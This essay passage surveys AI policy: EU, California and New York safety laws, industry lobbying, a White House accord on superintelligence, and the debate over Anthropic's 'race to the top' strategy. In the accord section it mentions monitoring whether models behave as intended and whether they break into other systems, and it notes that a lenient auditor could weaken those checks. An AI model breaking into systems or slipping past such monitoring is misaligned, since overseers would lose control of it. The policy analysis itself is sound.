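Some laws already apply, though none limits how fast AI may advance. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, report major incidents and protect their models from theft. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect employees who report dangers. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage, which is far less harm than would threaten humanity's future. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules but a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

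Requirements to publish plans are useful only if companies take them seriously. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 but works from another. He suspects that a determined company could get around any rule regulators wrote for such reports.

Much of the industry has tried to prevent stricter laws. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with over $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its backers argue that different rules in every state would slow American companies and help China. A single strong federal law would also spare companies the real cost of satisfying 50 different regulators. In 2025 Republicans in Congress instead tried to block state AI laws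 for ten years without passing a federal law to replace them, and the Senate rejected the plan 99 to 1.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says that Anthropic has lobbied for only one federal bill, an industry draft of October 2026. The bill would override some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei's November essay argues instead that states should be free to pass stricter laws, and that companies that obey the rules should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Bullock says he will believe the essay when Anthropic supports a bill that matches it.

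### The White House accord

President Trump has consistently preferred speed. His Executive Order 14409 includes some national security measures but rules out requiring companies to get a licence before releasing a model. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* attacked the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The accusation had some basis, since Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while denying it advanced chips.

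On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company promises to do four things:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
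- have an internal team check that this monitoring works
- have an outside auditor or evaluator check it as well
- give an independent committee of its board responsibility for fixing any problems.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not choose a common auditor or a standard method of testing. A company could therefore pick a lenient auditor or method.

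The accord allows for later laws based on the same steps. It suits companies that want safety checks without a general slowdown, because each one remains responsible for its own technology. In a message reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the accord should give people more confidence that AI will work as intended. That confidence is reasonable for faults that a company can find and correct in time, but the accord does nothing to reduce the pressure to release a model before the checks are complete.

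### Why did people who feared AI help to build it?

Some of the people and donors most worried about existential risk helped create the AI companies now racing each other. Musk and Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because they feared Google would control advanced AI alone. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on its board. It said it expected most of the benefit to come from influencing OpenAI's approach to safety, rather than from the money. In 2021 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large round of investment. The following year, most of a $580 million round for Anthropic came from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, FTX, whose charitable fund supported longtermist projects.

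Amodei (2026) explains his own reasons in the November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that several groups would build powerful AI anyway, so the danger depends on how carefully they do it, and that a successful company could start a "race to the top" by showing that safe practices are affordable. When new employees tell him they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

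He admits that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Suppose Anthropic's example leads every company to remove a tenth of the risk of catastrophe. If the extra competition also brings dangerous AI forward by a year, and that year of safety research would have removed another tenth, the two effects cancel. Nobody has measured either effect. The spread of outside evaluators from Anthropic to OpenAI is some evidence that other companies follow Anthropic's example, and the speed of releases in 2026 is some evidence that competition is speeding up the field.

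Mowshowitz thinks that even the best current safety standards are far too low, so getting companies to race to meet them doesn't justify speeding up the race to superintelligence. He adds that a company in second place can still set an example. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find this out in time. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included China and every other developer. If Amodei would not, his fear that authoritarian states will get there first can't be his main reason for continuing.

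Other critics suspect commercial motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be sincere, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when he proposed that the industry slow down together. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November essay. Investors evidently did not expect the plan to ruin Anthropic, though a one-day rise can't show why Amodei wrote the essay.

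A leading AI company may favor a slowdown because it would preserve the company's lead. That is a good reason to let someone else write the rules, but it doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves.
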